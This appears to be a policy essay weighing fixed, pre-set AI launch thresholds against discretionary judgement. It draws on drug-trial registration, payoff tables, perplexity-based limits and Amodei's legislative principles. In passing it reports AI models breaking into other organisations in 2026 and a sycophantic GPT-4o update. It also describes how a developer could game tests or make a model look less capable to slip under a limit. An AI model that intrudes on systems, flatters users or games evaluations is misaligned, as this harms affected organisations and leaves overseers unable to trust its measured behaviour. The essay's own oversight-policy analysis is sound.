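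But competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that launches recklessly loses good engineers. Zvi likes the idea but suspects some recruits name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

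Recruits can admire a developer only for what they can see, such as a published risk report, and they can't see when a committee has interpreted an ambiguous test result generously. Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger for the leading company, which gives even a careful developer a reason to keep launching.

The pressure eases after accidents. Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had to account for models that had broken into other organisations, according to the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At such times, a careless launch may hurt business more than a late one. So the first premise is true of ordinary launches but not all launches, and the weeks after an accident are probably the best time to write strict criteria.

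### Does the pressure change decisions?

No one has tested whether the same people judge the same model differently when a launch date is approaching. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent).

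After the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, researchers had to declare their main outcome before they had results. Until then, they could measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure, and build the paper around whichever looked best. If a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the declared one, so nearly half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards.

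Registration may not explain the whole fall. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over these decades, so a new drug had less to add. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither the choice of comparison treatment nor industry sponsorship accounted for the change, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes around 2000.

The study supports part of the second premise. Honest, well-trained people with a stake in a result reached more favourable conclusions when they could decide afterwards what counted. A developer that reruns a behaviour test and keeps the best run has the same freedom.

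Pre-set launch criteria differ from drug trial registration in an important way. A researcher testing a drug hopes to find an effect, while a developer testing for dangerous abilities hopes to find nothing. Registration stops the researcher from picking a lucky success, but it does much less to stop a developer from finding nothing because its testers had only three days and poor tools. A launch criterion must therefore specify the testing effort as well as the pass mark. Specifying effort is less necessary in a trial registry.

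A drug also stays the same throughout its trial, while a developer may retrain its model between tests. Trials of heart drugs can count heart attacks, but a developer assessing the risk of biological attacks has to use proxies. A drug company registers its plan with an outside body and then needs a regulator's permission to sell, whereas a developer usually keeps its own plan and decides for itself whether to release the model.

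There is little direct evidence about AI launches, and it points both ways. OpenAI set aside its testers' unease about a GPT-4o update because the update had good scores, then released it and later rolled it back. In that case, the testers' judgement was a better guide than the scores. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although no published limit required it to.

Companies using their own discretion can be stricter than their written rules require. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run even though it had already deleted its duty to pause. Both companies would have been less careful if meeting their written criteria had obliged them to go ahead.

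None of this counts against a rule that only forbids release, such as "do not release unless the model passes", because the company can still refuse to release a model that passes. The argument for fixed thresholds supports only this kind of rule, since its second premise is that judgement under pressure is too lenient. People who object that rigid thresholds would stop a company from acting on its worries are usually attacking a different rule, "release if the model passes", which no major developer has proposed.

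### Can a fixed criterion track the danger?

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds for intolerable risk as one of the few mechanisms that might make a company refuse to release a model. It gives a case where a threshold did some good. In March 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for cyber attacks. Google said a revision within a few months might reach the critical level, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

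"Well enough" in the third premise means better than the judgement that the criterion would replace. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models a developer wants to launch are dangerous, and that it could decide in either of these ways:

| Method | Dangerous models stopped, out of 10 | Safe models stopped, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 9 | 9 |
| Judgement under pressure | 6 | 1 |

Half of the models that the threshold stops are safe. Compared with judgement, it stops three more dangerous models but wrongly delays eight more safe ones. The threshold is therefore better if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.7 times as bad as wrongly delaying a safe one. Releasing a dangerous model is far worse than that if the danger is a biological attack, but may not be if the danger is that the model flatters its users.

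The figures are invented, and the case for a threshold depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the threshold caught only five of the ten dangerous models, it would be worse than judgement in both columns. So immature measurement is a serious objection. Ziosi and colleagues find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field, because the technology changes fast. Newman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins for this reason. A wide margin makes it less likely that a dangerous model is released, but it also blocks more safe ones, and it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

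Tying release to a test also gives the developer a reason to train for it. A model could learn to behave perfectly in the kinds of situations the test covers without improving elsewhere. The test would then no longer be a good measure of the model's general behavior, even if it had been one before launches depended on it.

Fixing the criterion without revealing the tasks would prevent the developer from training on them. An outside assessor could write the tasks, set the pass mark, and put both in a file. The assessor would then publish the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. After the test, the assessor would release the file so that anyone could confirm that the tasks and pass mark were the original ones. The developer could still train on similar tasks, so the assessor would need new kinds of task for each major model.

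A third difficulty is that nobody can set a threshold for a harm they haven't thought of. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and surrounding software. They also say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

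Thresholds fixed in advance cover only the harms people have listed, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. They are still worth keeping for those harms, because a model that helps with biological weapons is dangerous whether or not it also does something unexpected. A developer can also fix in advance a minimum period of open-ended testing and a rule that any serious surprise delays the launch until someone has investigated it.

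False alarms do harm when they make a hospital wait months for a useful tool, or deprive the people who defend software of a model that finds flaws before criminals do. The harm is reduced because a model that crosses a capability threshold can often still launch with stronger safeguards, as GPT-6 Astra did, or go to vetted users first. A developer can also end a mistaken delay at any time, whereas it can never fully undo a mistaken release. But a company that has too many false alarms will want to weaken its thresholds, so an overly cautious criterion may not last.

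The third premise is therefore most convincing for severe harms, because a mistaken release is so much worse than a mistaken delay that even a mediocre test can be worth following. It is also fairly convincing for behaviour that a developer can define and count. It fails where nobody has a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones. In those cases, a company would do better to state in advance who will judge the model and on what evidence than to invent a threshold.

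### Would anyone notice a departure?

Publishing a criterion lets people catch a company breaking it. Critics objected when xAI removed its numerical limits and when Anthropic rewrote its policy, which was a modest penalty for both companies.

However, the developer usually runs the test, scores it and writes the report. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies' capability thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one, or to compare companies' requirements. The break-ins of 2026 show how much outsiders depend on developers for facts. According to KTVU's list, Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, which no outsider could have done. Google disclosed in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, that Gemini had broken into three companies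 in May.

A company can also write reports that make its conduct look better than it is. Zvi doesn't see how anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says that when developers don't respect the spirit of the exercise, readers can do no more than notice. Companies can change their own frameworks too, so a company that rewrites a criterion before its model fails it hasn't departed from its framework.

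A company may gain by departing from its thresholds even if people notice. If launching early gains the company G, and the chance of being caught is q, then a penalty C deters it only if q × C is greater than G. If a month's head start is worth $100 million and the chance of detection is one in five, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million for each violation, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits and staff who leave.

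The fourth premise is therefore false at present for most voluntary frameworks. This doesn't defeat the argument, because people can make the premise true by raising q and C. Outside evaluators with access to logs raise q, and laws with large penalties, or the power to block a release, raise C. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his reason, that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

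### Handing the lead to a rival

Binding a company to thresholds fixed in advance could be a mistake if a less careful rival would then take its place, even if all four premises are true of that company. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its duty to pause.

Take two developers, Larch and a rival, whose new models both fail a threshold. If one releases early while the other waits, it gains $300 million at the other's expense. Each early release also costs both companies an expected $100 million, because a disaster with either model would bring lawsuits and restrictions on the whole industry. Larch's results, in millions of dollars, are:

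| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Larch waits | 0 | −400 |
| Larch releases | +200 | −200 |

Larch does better by releasing whether or not its rival does, and the rival is in the same position. Both therefore release and lose $200 million each, though neither would have lost anything if both had waited. If Larch alone promised to wait, it would be worse off and the rival would still release.

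A shared threshold changes the result if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. If Larch were certain to pay more than $200 million for releasing a model that fails, waiting would be its better choice in both columns. OpenAI's proposals in the autumn of 2026 followed this logic. In September, Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and said that certain safety bars should come first if developers can't meet them without slowing down. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders later argued that common standards would let companies keep building without putting the more cautious ones at a disadvantage.

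Shared thresholds answer the objection only for the companies that adopt them. A developer outside the agreement, perhaps in another country, gains more by releasing while the others wait. Companies that negotiate a common threshold may also settle on whatever the least careful of them will accept. Still, Anterola and colleagues see a potential race to the bottom if there is no common minimum, and even a weak minimum would stop companies from going lower.

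China is the outsider that American companies mention most. WSOC-TV reports that Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The wait equals between a sixth and a half of the lead, but a developer would lose less time than that because its researchers could keep using older models. To protect the lead, he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres. Zvi thinks the American lead leaves more room for caution than Amodei allows.

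Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Besides competition with rivals, Amodei's essay gives two reasons against an indefinite pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Both apply whatever China does. Someone who holds these views may want a shared threshold that slows everyone down, but will want developers to be able to meet it and proceed.

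### Three proposals from November 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a threshold fixed in advance in his 22 November post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage.

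Perplexity comes from the probability p that a model gave to each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Lower is better. Taking natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among e^0.99, or 2.7, equally likely tokens. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures:

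| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model that began solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects but can't name |

The last row is the reason for the proposal. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the next abilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". Most thresholds cover a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and miss dangers nobody listed. A limit on general ability would stop developers before they found out what the danger was, but it would be hard to set well. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear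 at which values. Nobody can therefore say whether 0.7 is too late or far too early.

Davidmanheim points out that companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If the first model's system splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,700, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.61. A limit of 0.7 would stop the second model and let the first continue. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but not the other differences Pachocki acknowledges, such as the text each company tests on.

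A limit on perplexity alone would also miss a lot of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A limit set a little below GPT-4's value would have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 but could have let the more capable GPT-5.2 through. He still considers the measure highly useful, and quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks it is much better than measuring the computing power used in training, since companies keep finding ways to achieve more with less computing power.

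Perplexity also has an advantage as a ceiling because training on the test text, by accident or on purpose, makes a model look more capable and so closer to the limit. To evade the limit, a developer would have to make its model look less capable, for example by leaving a kind of text out of early training and adding it later. According to The Vanguard USA, neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it describes any other developer agreeing to the limits.

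Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They give a different reason for limits, arguing that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far more capable than they can understand. They therefore want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They also say developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

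This is a much larger claim than Pachocki's. His proposal would allow AI to pass the first limit once a technical milestone was met. Altman and Brockman also ask how much smarter than people society wants AI to become. Better monitoring wouldn't settle that question, and neither would measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, because nobody judges human intelligence that way. NDTV Profit reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI left open how it would be enforced.

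Amodei's essay, published a few hours earlier, is about enforcement. It outlines legislation with five principles, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) describes what each would require:

1. Developers would assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before public release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
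2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, officials could block its release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access close to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
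5. Officials could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

The second and fifth principles both allow officials to stop a launch. The second would require them to judge that a risk is unacceptable, while the fifth would have them apply a threshold. A threshold is closer to the argument's conclusion and would give a company clearer warning of what to prepare. Either principle would support the fourth premise far more than a published policy can, because the developer would no longer decide whether it had kept its word.

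The merits of fixed thresholds depend heavily on where the law would set them. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft that Politico obtained in October. The draft sets the limit at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A limit like this also needs a minimum probability, because almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to 50 deaths.

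Zvi supports most of the five principles but worries that the tests and audits would be unenforceable. Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Under their bill, developers could not cross that threshold, whatever safeguards they had.

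Congress may be more receptive from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may be unreceptive. President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up.

### Designs between a rule and a free hand

A developer or a legislature can set a rule between an automatic verdict and unlimited discretion. Suppose Larch has promised to use its strictest safeguards if it releases a model that scores above 60 on a test of biological troubleshooting. Its new model scores 62, but some staff believe a few questions leaked into the training data and the true score is about 57.

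| Design | What happens to Larch's model |
|---|---|
| The threshold triggers a review | A panel must meet and examine the result. It may still approve the launch. |
| A fixed minimum, with judgement above it | The strict safeguards apply. The panel may demand more, but not less. |
| Changes only with notice and reasons | Larch may drop the leaked questions if it first publishes the change, its reasons and both scores. |
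| Outside adjudication | An independent assessor decides whether the leaked questions count. |

A threshold that triggers a review is the easiest kind for developers to accept, and they already use it. Google's alert thresholds, for example, lead to closer analysis, not a refusal to release. A review suits tests that are too crude to justify a verdict, and it ensures that someone examines the results. But the panel meets when the pressure to launch is greatest, so a review addresses the second premise only if the panel's members are independent of the launch or the developer has fixed in advance what they must find before they may approve.

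A fixed minimum addresses the second premise, since the panel can only make the outcome stricter. It also keeps the kind of discretion that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks already works this way, because reviewers may raise a severity level but not lower it. Amodei similarly wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. The drawback is that Larch has to apply its strict safeguards even if its staff are right about the leaked questions. That is tolerable if the minimum covers only severe harms and the safeguards are ready, but it would be very frustrating if Larch had fixed a minimum for everything it measures.

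A rule requiring notice of changes lets a company correct a bad test, which the first two designs don't provide for. Its value depends largely on when the notice is due. OpenAI's legal framework and the EU's Code both allow a company to give notice after the change, so under either, Larch could drop the questions and launch before anyone objected. Requiring notice 30 days before a change would give outsiders time to ask why Larch found the questions suspicious only after the model had failed. An urgent change that makes a criterion stricter could take effect immediately.

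Outside adjudication is the only one of these designs that takes the decision away from people who profit from the launch. Newman and colleagues want outsiders to help choose the thresholds as well as check the results, as regulators do for food and medicines. They doubt that industry bodies count as outsiders, because the leading developers provide almost all of their funding. OpenAI hasn't always welcomed outside adjudication. In June 2026, Altman urged Congress to reject government approval of models before release and to fund testing by the Department of Commerce instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three months later OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, though rules can require testing without giving anyone the power to block a release.

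An outside judge, such as a government, also needs written criteria fixed in advance, because officials face pressures of their own. The US government doesn't appear to have published any criteria when it suspended two of Anthropic's models.

The designs work better together. In Larch's case, an assessor could hold the test and rule on the leaked questions, and the minimum would stay in force until the ruling. The dispute would probably delay the launch by a week or two. If Larch lost, it would have to add the strict safeguards. If it won, it could launch without them and publish both scores.
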